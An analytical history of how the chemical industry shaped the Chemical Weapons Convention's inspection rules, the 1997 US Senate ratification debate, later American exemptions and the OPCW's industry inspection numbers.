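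Companies filed far fewer declarations than early estimates had suggested. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that 200 to 300 American plants would exceed the Schedule 2 threshold and roughly 1,000 the Schedule 3 threshold, while at least 10,000 made enough organic chemicals to come under the broader category. But Goldman (2002), an official at the US Commerce Department, said that his office processed a little over 700 declarations a year. The figures are not directly comparable, because one declared site can contain many plants. The estimates were also rough, and in 1993 it was still unclear how far the definition of an organic chemical covered polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. Excluding most polymers could have exempted many plants.

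### The industry's 1991 proposal

Before 1991, the plan for routine inspections focused on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Western companies would therefore have received most of the visits and done most of the paperwork. A government that wanted to cheat could have used an ordinary chemical plant that was not on the list.

In June 1991, the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to go much further and open every chemical plant in the world that could make weapons agents or their ingredients to random inspection. Any one plant would be unlikely to be visited, but countries would share the burden more evenly, and using ordinary plants to cheat would be riskier. In return, the industry wanted inspection procedures that let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

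The US government initially favored the proposal. Then it realized that the new rules could bring routine international inspections to some highly sensitive military facilities, because these also made or stored chemicals covered by the treaty. To prevent this, American negotiators narrowed the definition of facilities subject to routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition because they thought inspections would hold back their young chemical industries.

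Governments were still arguing about this a year later. The chairman wrote in June 1992 that the hardest question about industry was how much of it to cover. Some delegations wanted a "deep and narrow" system, with thorough inspections of a few plants, and others a "broad and shallow" one. A third position was to exclude everything beyond Schedule 3. The chairman proposed a broad list of sites, offset by a high reporting threshold, limited access for inspectors and a focus on plants that worked with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. He also delayed inspections of unlisted chemical plants until the fourth year after the treaty took effect, which turned out to be 2000.

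The treaty therefore covers many more plants than the original plan, but fewer than the industry had asked for. The industry wanted reporting to depend on whether a plant could make weapons agents, but under the final rules it depends mostly on how much the plant produces. A plant with suitable equipment that makes 25 tonnes of a phosphorus compound, on a site with a total output of 150 tonnes, does not have to report. Small batch plants like this, which often switch products, could be among the easier ones to misuse.

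The surviving account of the proposal comes largely from the industry's side. The Office of Technology Assessment relied on an article by Carpenter, who also sat on the advisory panel for the office's study. The office cited no source for the American change of mind, although its reviewers included a Pentagon official and a consultant to the US arms control agency, who were well placed to correct a mistake. The office said that negotiators expanded the system in response to the proposal. But the chairman's note doesn't mention the proposal, and justifies broad coverage as a way to build confidence between countries and encourage trade and cooperation in chemistry. Perhaps the companies' main contribution was that governments wanting broad coverage no longer had to worry that the largest Western manufacturers would fight it.

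### Why companies asked for more inspections

The proposal shows that industry does not always want less verification, but some companies also stood to benefit from it. If the OPCW could carry out 200 random inspections a year and had 2,000 plants to choose from, each plant would face a 10 percent chance of a visit. With 20,000 plants, the chance would fall to 1 percent. Adding other companies' plants to the list would therefore have made inspections less likely for companies already on it, unless the OPCW hired many more inspectors.

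Western firms would also have gained relative to their competitors. Inspections and reporting cost money and can expose trade secrets, and under the original plan these burdens would have fallen mainly on Western firms. Broader coverage would have imposed some of them on rivals elsewhere. The prospect of these burdens explains developing countries' resistance better than indifference to chemical weapons does.

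But the CMA's members owned most of the American industry's capacity, so much of the additional American output open to inspection would have been their own. The offer was therefore probably not just a way to push the burden onto others. The companies seem to have been willing to accept a small chance of inspection at many plants, provided that inspectors had limited access.

Smaller American companies had little say in this. Most lacked the time and money to follow the talks in Geneva, and many did not know that the treaty would affect them. When the US arms control agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars about the treaty in early 1993, only 110 took part. "Industry" in the 1991 episode therefore means large manufacturers and their trade associations, which could afford specialists in the rules. Small batch producers might well have preferred the narrower system.

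The episode also shows that companies are not always responsible for gaps in a treaty's coverage. The US government cut back a proposal from its own chemical industry because it wanted to keep inspectors out of military sites. Both had secrets to protect, but the industry would accept inspectors at many more plants if it could control what they saw, whereas the government wanted to keep some places off the list entirely. The industry's support remained conditional even after negotiators had finished the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that if companies came to find the inspections too onerous, they could start a political backlash that would make the treaty harder to carry out.

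## How chemical inspections work and how they protect trade secrets

In 1991 the large chemical manufacturers offered to open many more plants to inspectors, provided that companies could control what the inspectors saw. The CWC's rules for routine inspections largely follow that offer. Inspectors can check whether a plant is making weapons agents, while the company keeps much of its manufacturing process secret. Challenge inspections raised a harder problem because they can also cover military bases and intelligence sites.

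### A routine inspection, from notice to report

The OPCW first tells the host government that a team is coming. The plant's chemicals determine how much warning it gets and how long the team can stay. The Office of Technology Assessment summarized the rules in 1993:

| Type of plant | Notice | Longest visit | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | 24 hours | Set by the facility agreement | Required |
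| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 48 hours | 96 hours | Required, unless the OPCW and the government both waive it |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 120 hours | 24 hours | Optional |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | Optional |

A phosgene plant gets five days to prepare for a one-day inspection, while a thiodiglycol plant gets two days to prepare for an inspection of up to four days. Longer notice helps an honest company protect its trade secrets, but gives a cheating one more time to remove evidence.

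The OPCW and the National Authority negotiate the facility agreement for a Schedule 2 plant during the first inspection, with close involvement from the plant's owners. The agreement lists the areas inspectors can enter, where they can take samples and which records they can audit. It can leave out research laboratories, pilot plants and production units unrelated to the treaty. At less sensitive plants, managers and inspectors usually work out an informal plan when the team arrives. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that Schedule 3 plants might want a full agreement anyway, because it would settle the limits in advance.

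The office expected a typical team to have six to ten members, including a chemical engineer, a process engineer, an analytical chemist and interpreters. Company employees escort the team, sometimes along with government officials. The inspectors look at the equipment first. Making nerve agents usually requires corrosion-resistant reactors and special containment, so an expert can sometimes see that a plant is not equipped to make them. But a government that cared little about its workers or the environment could use ordinary reactors and replace them as they corroded.

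Inspectors can ask plant staff to take samples while the inspectors watch. Traces of a weapons agent can remain in the production line, in the waste or even on the walls and floor, and portable instruments can detect them. The chemical industry asked for a treaty provision that lets a company request that all analysis take place on site and establish only whether chemicals covered by the treaty are present. The inspectors then learn nothing about the company's other products.

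This protection makes the test less informative. *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 assessment of the treaty's first two years by the arms control specialist Amy Smithson, describes some of the limits. A positive result from the inspectors' instruments could mean either a weapons agent or a dual-use ingredient, and a negative result could mean that the chemical was missing from the OPCW's incomplete database. A cheat could also clean the production line, or use the same reactors to make methyl parathion, a pesticide closely related to sarin. If the results are unclear, the treaty allows the team to send a sample to an outside laboratory, although the United States has passed a law against sending samples abroad.

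The inspectors also audit records, comparing the raw materials a plant used with the product it made and shipped. If a plant used enough raw material for 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol but recorded making only 45, they would ask what happened to the rest. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that access to records arguably posed the greatest risk to trade secrets. It expected companies to be able to withhold reaction temperatures, catalysts, yields and lists of customers and suppliers. Inspectors lose significant information without the customer list, which would be good evidence of what the chemical is for.

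Before leaving, the team gives the host a draft of its findings and tries to resolve any remaining questions. Its report also describes how well the host cooperated.

### Managed access and shrouded equipment

Managed access procedures let the host shield equipment, records or whole areas, as long as it answers the inspectors' question in some other way. Negotiators designed them mainly for challenge inspections, but companies use the same methods during routine visits.

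Suppose a plant makes thiodiglycol in one reactor and a specialty solvent in the next. The solvent is profitable because the company has found the best temperature and pressure for the reaction, and both appear on a control panel that inspectors will walk past. The company covers the panel before they arrive. The inspectors can still see how big the second reactor is and where its pipes lead. If they suspect that someone is diverting thiodiglycol into it to make mustard agent, they can ask for a sample. The company might refuse to take one from the middle of the process, because it would contain a secret catalyst, but offer samples of what goes into the reactor and what comes out.

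Shrouds cost money and can make a plant harder to run. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a piece of tape over a label or gauge would often be enough, and that the company could also move an object to another room or turn it around.

The two sides may disagree about whether an alternative is good enough. Inspectors cannot force a company to remove a shroud, so a good deal depends on the company's goodwill. But they can report that the company failed to satisfy them, which would make it look as if it had something to hide. The Office of Technology Assessment expected this to keep companies reasonable. It also expected inspectors to keep their requests reasonable, to avoid controversy.

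### Keeping the data confidential

Companies also worried about what would happen to their information after the inspectors left. Negotiators added a confidentiality annex to the treaty in response to suggestions from the world's chemical industry. It requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs, classify what companies mark as confidential, and show it only to staff who need it. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A special commission handles disputes over leaks, and the OPCW's director-general can waive the legal immunity of an inspector who commits a serious breach.

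The power to waive an inspector's immunity accomplishes little unless the inspector is in a country willing to prosecute. But if prosecution were easier, a government that was violating the treaty could threaten honest inspectors with false accusations of spying.

Hiring inspectors was another problem, because people who understand chemical plants well enough to inspect them have often worked for chemical companies and may want to do so again. Some analysts proposed barring inspectors from industry jobs for at least five years after they left the OPCW. Others wanted the organization to train its own inspectors from scratch. Governments can also reject individual inspectors, but a rejection takes effect only after 30 days, so that they can't use it to delay a visit.

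American companies also worried that their own government might release their secrets. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including foreigners, request government documents. It exempts trade secrets, but the industry thought the courts had interpreted this exemption too narrowly. A study commissioned by the CMA found that a trained engineer could combine harmless-looking pieces of regulatory data to work out a company's technology. It also found that many chemical companies were already getting their competitors' filings by hiring law firms or consultants to request them anonymously.

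### The trial inspections and the Geneva forum

By 1993, countries preparing for the treaty had held more than 200 trial inspections at their own government and industrial sites. The first American trial took place in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, which made DMMP, a Schedule 2 chemical. Akzo spent about 100 hours of staff time preparing, at a cost of $10,000. Industry representatives distrusted the cost figure because a real inspection would involve foreigners and probably different procedures.

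The second trial, in March 1990, was at the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, which made thiodiglycol. Participants rehearsed the whole routine process, including a declaration, a first inspection, a facility agreement and a return visit. Inspectors would need some sensitive drawings again, so Alcolac put them in a locked container at the plant. The inspectors took away only some calculations and sketches for their report.

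In September 1990, the government tested a challenge inspection with managed access at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana. The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and whose job was to steal its secrets. By looking around and reading records, he learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money.

The test made spying easier than a real inspection would. The spy had two and a half days to concentrate on spying, had no inspection work to do, and was under less supervision than his colleagues. The trial showed that a skilled engineer could learn something valuable from a visit, but not how often a real inspector would have the chance.

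Company experts also brought their experience to Geneva. The industry forum that grew out of the 1989 Canberra conference included the CMA and trade associations from Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain. The Office of Technology Assessment credited the forum with several provisions that limited how intrusive inspections could be and protected company information. Will Carpenter, who led the CMA's work on the treaty, said that the industry managed "to bring the diplomats to reality." Carpenter had an interest in claiming influence, but the confidentiality annex and the limits on sampling suggest that his claim was at least partly true.

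### How much spying inspections would add

The chemical industry had good reason to fear espionage. Rohm and Haas, a Philadelphia company, spent more than five years tracing the theft of a latex paint formula to an Australian competitor that was copying its product. In a 1992 survey of American companies, eight of the 11 chemical firms that responded reported attempts to steal their information. They counted 21 incidents and gave costs for six, which totaled $86.25 million. The sample is tiny, and companies that had suffered thefts were probably more likely to reply.

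Foreign inspectors were also new to almost all American chemical plants, which were used to domestic government inspectors. The exceptions were a few drug companies that sold sterile products in Britain and accepted visits from the British medicines regulator, with one or two months' notice.

The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless thought that inspections might add little to the threat, because they would be a poor way to spy. A company that tried it would need to recruit an inspector, get him onto the team for the right plant, and tell him exactly what to look for. He would then have to find it during a short visit under escort. Hiring, bribing or blackmailing someone who worked at the plant would almost certainly be easier. In the 1992 survey, current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the chemical industry's incidents.

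The office was more worried about small firms. A large manufacturer can survive the loss of one process, but some custom producers depend on being unusually good at a single reaction, and an expert might recognize their method by looking at the equipment. Inspectors might also reveal secrets by accident while discussing their work with one another. The office thought better everyday security would reduce losses to spies of every kind.

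The Pentagon estimated that preparing for an inspection might cost $200,000 to $500,000 at a large, complex plant doing secret work, such as making composite materials for stealth aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that this was too high, partly because a company would have to buy its shrouds only once.

### Challenge inspections, from 1984 to the final treaty

Routine inspections cannot find a factory that a government leaves out of its declaration. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush went to Geneva to present an American draft treaty that would let inspectors go anywhere at any time, with no right of refusal. Smithson wrote that the proposal shocked other governments. At that time the United States and the Soviet Union still checked each other's compliance with arms treaties from a distance, using satellites and other intelligence. They began routine inspections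 of each other's missile sites only in 1988.

The final treaty kept the principle that no site is off limits, but it gave the host much more control over what inspectors see. At an undeclared site, the team should arrive within 48 hours of the host receiving notice. The two sides can then negotiate over access for up to 72 hours, so the inspectors may not get in for about five days. They then have 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend the visit. The host has to provide only the minimum information needed to show that it is complying, and does not have to reveal military or business secrets. American negotiators also insisted on language that lets a government take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches.

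The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can also block an inspection before it starts, if it decides within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the scope of the treaty. Blocking it takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members support it or abstain. Countries with large chemical industries have extra weight on the Council, which gives them some protection against inspections meant for spying, but they would still need many other votes to block one.

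### Military secrets and business secrets in the retreat

The United States was testing managed access at Monsanto's plant only six years after proposing inspections with no right of refusal. Military secrecy seems to have been the main reason for the change. The Office of Technology Assessment considered it a much greater problem than trade secrets, especially in challenge inspections of military and intelligence facilities. The same concern had led the American government to narrow the industry's 1991 proposal on routine inspections.

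Chemical companies had less to fear from challenge inspections. A government that requests one is accusing another of breaking the treaty, and it would be unlikely to take that political risk over a commercial plant that inspectors could already visit routinely. During the negotiations, the industry favored routine inspections partly because they would make challenge inspections of companies rarer.

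Business secrecy still played some part. The Monsanto trial tested managed access at a commercial plant, and the constitutional language protects companies as well as private homes. Defense contractors' trade secrets may also be military secrets. But business interests explain the details of routine inspections, such as the limits on sampling and auditing, better than they explain the retreat from the 1984 proposal. American negotiators may have talked so much about trade secrets because it was easier than discussing what the Pentagon wanted to hide.

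### How inspectors lost access after 1997

Inspections began in June 1997. In the United States, inspectors could at first visit only sites connected with chemical weapons, because the government did not declare the country's commercial plants until May 2000. Smithson found the American escorts very obstructive, and one person familiar with the inspections joked that they had to call Washington about even trivial changes. When one team brought the wrong electrical adapter, officials refused to lend them another or let them buy one nearby, because it would not be approved equipment. Another time, officials turned back equipment because the name on its seals differed from the one on the approved list.

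Other disputes were more serious. The Army stored some of its chemical agents in large metal containers, and officials refused to let inspectors weigh them, citing safety. Privately, they admitted that weighing would reveal inaccuracies in the American declaration, because the containers were not all equally full. India then objected to weighing equipment too, and Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments almost word for word to limit checks on their own munitions. Smithson relied heavily on anonymous interviews, so some of these stories are hard to check. These disputes concerned government sites, where no company had secrets to protect.

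By 2001 the problem had spread to industry. Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?*, reported that host governments were limiting access to plant sites and records so much that inspectors could not get the data they needed. Treaty members had also agreed that a host could keep any recording equipment it believed inspectors had not properly cleared of irrelevant data. Before leaving an industrial site, inspectors had to let officials copy everything in their notebooks, laptops and cameras, even though the treaty was supposed to make those records inviolable so that inspectors could work without interference. A host that can read all the inspectors' notes can also learn what made them suspicious.

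American officials drew the boundaries of plant sites so narrowly that inspectors could not establish that banned chemicals were absent. The officials agreed that establishing this was an important aim, but said inspectors had to identify a specific "ambiguity" before they could look at undeclared plants on the same site. The treaty gives this position some support, since it ties access to other parts of a site to clearing up ambiguities. But a cheat would probably do the illegal work in an undeclared plant, and inspectors who can't enter it may never find an ambiguity to cite.

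Companies do not seem to have caused this dispute. Tucker wrote that the inspected firms were generally prepared to compromise, but government officials, notably at the Commerce Department, refused. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same companies' sites repeatedly, so the burden fell on the firms.

Challenge inspections fared even worse, and no government requested one in the treaty's first four years. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia argued that a government could request one only after trying every form of consultation, although the treaty makes consultation optional. The United States publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons but did not ask for an inspection there. Tucker suggested that the United States may have wanted to protect its intelligence sources, or feared that Iran would demand an inspection in return.

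He urged the United States to request a challenge inspection within a year, because the first one would become more politically contentious with each year of disuse. By 2025, no country had requested one. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but a government considering cheating now has little reason to expect a challenge.

### The number of inspections today

The OPCW has therefore had to rely mostly on routine inspections to monitor industry, and the number it can carry out depends heavily on funding. It conducted 140 industry inspections in 2000, but in February 2001 its director-general warned that unpaid dues might force it to cut the number to 25.

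Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, with 130 of each year's inspections set aside for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. This emphasis on ordinary plants is close to what the large manufacturers asked for in 1991. During the US ratification debate, the country's chemical industry repeatedly called the treaty's reporting and inspection burdens "reasonable and acceptable," according to Smithson.

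In *Programme and Budget of the OPCW 2026–2027*, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. That is an increase of about 15 percent, while the budget for all verification would rise by only 3 percent, from €33.2 million to €34.2 million.

Some governments wanted the full number of inspections sooner. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement on the draft budget, India regretted the plan for only 210 inspections in 2026 and argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 without a larger budget. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* added that 241 should be seen as a return to the old level, not an increase. This position is consistent with India's earlier attempt to restrict challenge inspections, because a routine inspection does not accuse anyone. The UK's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*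 also welcomed the return to 241 and called industry verification "a cornerstone of the Convention."

The 2027 budget was preliminary. The OPCW was to reassess its finances during 2026 and adjust the figure if necessary. When members adopted the budget, 32 of them were behind on their dues.

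## The US Senate vote of 1997 and the exemptions that followed

Chemical companies had won most of the protections they wanted by the time President George H. W. Bush signed the CWC in January 1993. But 34 senators could still defeat it, and the Senate did not vote until April 24, 1997, five days before the treaty took effect for the countries that had already joined. The industry's support made it harder for opponents to argue that inspections would ruin American business. Congress and the Clinton administration still added three exemptions that the industry apparently had not sought.

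### The associations that backed the treaty

Four trade associations urged the Senate to ratify the treaty. The CMA had 193 member companies by then, and the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association had more than 260, most of them small. PhRMA had more than 100, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization represented over 650 companies and affiliated groups. The administration publicized their letters in fact sheets such as *Business backs the CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. PhRMA's president also asked senators to make the implementing law a priority. Biotechnology companies risked little by supporting the treaty, because its member states were about to exempt plants that make organic chemicals through biological processes.

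The CMA did most of the arguing. Its president, Fred Webber, testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on April 15, 1997 (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed the treaty, and most of the witnesses criticized it. Webber brought a letter of support from his board, signed by executives from companies including Dow, DuPont, Monsanto, Occidental Petroleum and Bayer. Subsidiaries of the last two had refused to sell the Army a nerve gas ingredient in 1990.

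Webber argued that the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons and restricting exports of their ingredients, so the treaty would mainly make other countries do the same. The CMA had helped write the inspection rules and had tested them at its members' plants. Webber said that only about 200 American facilities would have to both file reports and accept routine inspections, and that most of them belonged to CMA members. His endorsement carried weight because he spoke largely for the companies that inspectors would visit.

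### Small companies and the cost of compliance

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had set out much of the opposing case in 1994. *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America* argued that inspections would impose heavy costs on companies and still fail to catch a determined cheat. It also called for a different treaty that would let the United States keep chemical weapons as a deterrent, a demand that no concession to business could have satisfied.

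Other opponents said that the CMA spoke only for big business. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher and former presidential candidate, told the committee that large manufacturers could manage the paperwork and might even welcome it, because it would burden smaller competitors more. Kevin Kearns made a similar case on behalf of the US Business and Industrial Council, which represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies. He put the cost of an inspection at $10,000 to $500,000. He also said that the reporting form might take only two and a half hours to fill in, but that gathering the information for it could take hundreds.

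Supporters and opponents disagreed about how many companies the treaty would affect. Forbes said up to 8,000, while the administration said about 2,000, of which some 1,800 would only have to report a range for their output of unlisted organic chemicals. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, brought the three-page form to the hearing to show how simple it was.

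Supporters also cited the National Federation of Independent Business, which had denied opposing the treaty and said the treaty would not affect its members. Kearns replied that most of those members ran businesses such as luncheonettes and insurance agencies, so their lack of concern was not evidence about how the treaty would affect manufacturers. He was right, but some of the manufacturers who did object had misunderstood the rules.

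Wayne Spears, whose California company made plastic pipe fittings and employed 1,100 people, said he was holding back an expansion because he did not know what he would have to report. Senator Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that Spears would not have to report anything or face routine inspections. The treaty covered producers of organic chemicals, not companies that bought them to make something else.

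The oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock wrote that compliance could cost it $500,000 a year. It expected to report seven chemicals, including chlorine and ammonia. None of the seven is organic or appears on the treaty's schedules, and refining was exempt anyway. The company admitted that it did not thoroughly understand the treaty.

These mistakes came partly from how the large companies had negotiated. Their specialists had spent years on the rules, while Spears said he had learned of the treaty from a senator. Some of the exemptions also still needed formal approval from the treaty's members, so a nervous manufacturer had some reason for doubt.

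### Trade secrets and the risk of a visit

Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, understood the rules better. Ralph Johnson, its vice president for environmental affairs, said that Dixie made no scheduled chemicals and that its declaration would not be unduly burdensome. He was worried about the inspection that might follow, which could cost $50,000. An inspector looking at a reactor might also learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and ingredients.

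Johnson explained why large producers could be more relaxed. Companies that make bulk chemicals such as ethylene can often buy the technology under license, and they compete on the size and location of their plants. Dixie made small batches using methods it had developed itself, and it depended on those methods to stay in business. According to Webber, Dixie was a CMA member, so the association's members did not all agree.

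Biden called the concern legitimate but said that Dixie was very unlikely to be inspected. The treaty allowed at most 20 routine inspections a year at American plants making Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, and by Biden's figures about 1,900 facilities or companies fell into those groups. A typical plant would face roughly a 1 percent chance of inspection each year. At $50,000 a visit, the average cost would be a little over $500 a year. These low odds are a good answer on cost but not on secrecy, because they would not help a company whose only valuable process was exposed.

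Johnson then asked whether treaty members could raise the limit of 20. Biden first said that the Senate would have to approve any increase, but later in the hearing he conceded that he might be wrong. In a letter that May, he told Johnson that members could in theory raise the limit, although the government thought this highly unlikely and would oppose it.

Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official who worked at a government weapons laboratory, described a different risk. In one government test, chemists identified some ingredients of secret rocket propellant formulas by analyzing soil and water collected just outside the production buildings. At one of two commercial chemical plants, samples taken outside revealed the product and some details of how the company made it.

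Reinsch replied that American officials would use managed access to keep inspectors away from secrets. Bailey answered that a dishonest inspector could wipe a surface with a handkerchief or collect air with a device disguised as a pen. Managed access was a weak defense against that kind of theft. But her tests, which showed what spies could learn if they got samples out, did not measure how often inspectors would try, and some of the tests used methods that treaty inspectors would not normally need.

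### Warrants and doubtful verification

Bailey and Forbes also raised a constitutional problem. If an American company refused to admit a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal warrant, which a judge could issue only on probable cause. But a country requesting an inspection did not have to show probable cause. The United States might then have to violate its Constitution or turn the inspectors away, and other countries could copy the refusal.

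Biden said the treaty did not override anyone's rights, because the government would seek a warrant whenever a company refused entry. He complained that critics would have called the treaty unconstitutional without this protection and were now calling it ineffective because of it. "They're both true," Bailey replied. The conflict was real, because any legal protection for American companies could also give a cheating government an excuse to refuse entry.

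Forbes thought the treaty was unverifiable in any case because someone could make chemical weapons in a basement or a bathtub. Senator John Kerry accepted that no treaty could be foolproof. But he said the United States had already decided to give up its chemical weapons, so the choice was between having some means of tracing their ingredients abroad and having none. Kerry's argument was stronger on this point, because rejecting the treaty would not have given the country a better way to find a hidden plant.

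### What staying out would have cost exporters

Companies also had a commercial reason to want ratification. The treaty restricts trade with countries that have not joined, to press them to join. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members. Three years after the treaty took effect, the same rule would apply to imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals. When a company sells Schedule 3 chemicals to a buyer in a non-member country, the exporting government must obtain a certificate from the buyer's government stating how the buyer will use them.

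If the United States had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a French ink maker could not have bought thiodiglycol from an American plant after April 2000. According to Biden, American negotiators had insisted on these trade penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush. The negotiators had meant to put pressure on hostile governments, but the penalties now threatened American exporters.

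The CMA's estimate of the damage kept changing. In 1996 it said that companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports. In March 1997, according to Helms, it lowered its upper estimate to $227 million. Webber told the committee that the correct figure was $500 million to $600 million in two-way trade (imports plus exports), and that the CMA had based it on government and industry data. The administration's fact sheets had also used the larger number. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* described it as $600 million in sales, while *Industry, business support CWC*, issued on the day of the hearing, described it as two-way trade.

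Helms also objected that a single pesticide, amiton, accounted for more than half of the $227 million, and that American companies sold it mostly to countries that had not ratified the treaty either. The treaty would not have stopped those sales. Webber did not have the figures and promised to send an analysis, but the committee had not received it when the record went to print.

If Helms was right, the exports directly at risk came to little more than $110 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. Ratification could still make commercial sense. Reinsch expected about 40 routine inspections a year at American commercial sites, which would cost $20 million a year at $500,000 each, the top of Kearns's range. This figure excludes the cost of reporting, and the companies that paid for inspections would not always be the ones that kept their exports.

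Webber said he most feared that other countries would go beyond the treaty's requirements. Germany had announced new restrictions on trade with non-members from April 29, and he thought informal barriers could spread to much of the industry's foreign trade. Helms doubted this, since Europeans owned some of the CMA's member companies. Webber's fear is hard to assess because the United States ratified in time.

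Helms also suspected that companies wanted the treaty to loosen American export controls. Webber said it was shameful to suggest that they wanted to supply hostile countries. He confirmed that the CMA had joined a coalition supporting a bill to reduce export controls, but said it did not want to abolish controls on weapons ingredients. The industry therefore had its own interests in supporting the treaty, though this did not make its judgment of the inspection rules wrong.

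### The vote and who deserves credit for it

The industry's support had not been enough the previous year, even though the CMA had supported a ban for almost two decades. On September 11, 1996, the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, wrote to senators warning them about "illusory" arms agreements, and the White House withdrew the treaty from consideration.

By April 1997, the administration faced a deadline, because the treaty would take effect on April 29 with or without the United States. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation called the deadline artificial in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Making America Less Secure* (1997). But *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) observed that it finally made Clinton concentrate on the treaty. It also made him more willing to bargain. He and the Republican majority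 leader, Trent Lott, agreed on 28 conditions for ratification. Dole changed his position and, on the eve of the vote, appeared at the White House to support the treaty.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. All 45 Democrats voted in favor, but Republicans split 29 to 26. Helms voted no, as did the chairmen of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees and every member of the Republican leadership except Lott.

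Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, credited the chemical industry, military commanders and Senate leaders with ratification, rather than the White House. Krepon and colleagues thought that Lott's support was probably essential and that Clinton's late campaigning was decisive. A later essay, Arms Control Wonk's *How Bob Dole Rescued the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gave Dole much of the credit.

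The failure in 1996 suggests that industry support alone could not get the treaty through the Senate, although an election campaign was an especially bad time to try. Senator Chuck Hagel, a Republican, told the hearing that he would decide on national security grounds and that commerce mattered much less to him. The CMA's endorsement probably helped most by making a yes vote safer for Republicans who already leaned that way. If the association had opposed the treaty, finding 22 Republican votes would have been much harder.

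### Three exemptions in American law

Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. The law contained three exemptions from the rules that the United States had helped negotiate.

The first exemption lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even though the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Some officials said the exemption was standard language and that no president would use it. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, replied that in that case its only effect was to encourage other countries to copy it.

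The second exemption forbids inspectors from sending samples abroad. Officials suggested donating a mobile American laboratory to the OPCW. Smithson thought this would not work, because treaty members had not approved such a laboratory and other governments would not trust an American analysis of an American sample.

The third reduces the number of plants that must report mixtures containing Schedule 3 chemicals. American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments to exempt mixtures containing less than 30 percent of such a chemical, but Congress set the cutoff at 80 percent. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a solution that is 60 percent a Schedule 3 chemical. That solution contains 600 tonnes of the chemical, three times the inspection threshold. The plant would have to report it and could be inspected under the 30 percent rule, but the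 American rule exempts the solution from both requirements.

Smithson wrote that the chemical industry had not asked Congress or the administration to reduce monitoring of its plants. She had campaigned for ratification alongside the industry, so she may have judged it generously. Her account of the informal agreement on 30 percent is still good evidence for her claim, because companies determined to get 80 percent would have had little reason to accept the lower figure. It does not rule out quiet lobbying by individual firms, and the change meant that some of them did not have to report.

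The evidence points more clearly to the government as the source of the ban on taking samples out of the country. The ban began as one of the 28 conditions, and Krepon and colleagues reported that it came more from a concession the president's National Security Council staff offered in advance than from Republican demands. Even Kearns, who opposed the treaty on behalf of business, had told the Senate that keeping samples in the country would not solve the problem, because spies would take them secretly. The large companies had already won the right to request analysis on site.

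The president's right to refuse inspections helps an ordinary chemical company even less, because it protects national security rather than trade secrets. The Clinton administration also expected any challenge inspections to involve military sites more often than commercial ones, although Bailey had warned that drug and biotechnology companies were likely targets too. Tucker wrote that the administration had accepted the exemptions as part of its deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification.

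Companies had asked for ratification, limits on what inspectors could see, simple forms and a prompt implementing law, and they got most of this except the prompt law. The exemptions went beyond what companies had requested and damaged the system they had helped design. Smithson reported that two governments soon told the OPCW they would copy the US ban on sending samples abroad, and by 2001 Tucker reported that India and Russia were taking steps to duplicate American exemptions.

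### The late declaration and the European refusal

The United States declared its commercial plants to the OPCW in early May 2000, almost three years late. Congress and the administration took 18 months to pass the implementing law. Federal agencies then argued over which would be in charge until Clinton settled it by executive order in June 1999. The government published draft rules for companies that July, but still had to finalize them and collect the data.

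Levy blamed the bureaucracy for the delay and found no resistance from industry. This is plausible, since PhRMA had asked for a quick implementing law and, before the vote, the Commerce Department had drafted the forms with the CMA's help. But American companies benefited from the delay, because inspectors could not make routine visits to their plants in the meantime.

European companies received many of the inspections instead. According to Levy, European governments complained that their countries had received close to 60 percent of all industry inspections in 1998. France, Germany, Italy and China threatened to stop admitting inspectors until the United States filed its declaration. Tucker reported that the European states carried out this threat in 1999. That June, the OPCW's director-general said industry inspections would fall to "a token rate" for the rest of the year, although his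 staff could have handled two or three a week.

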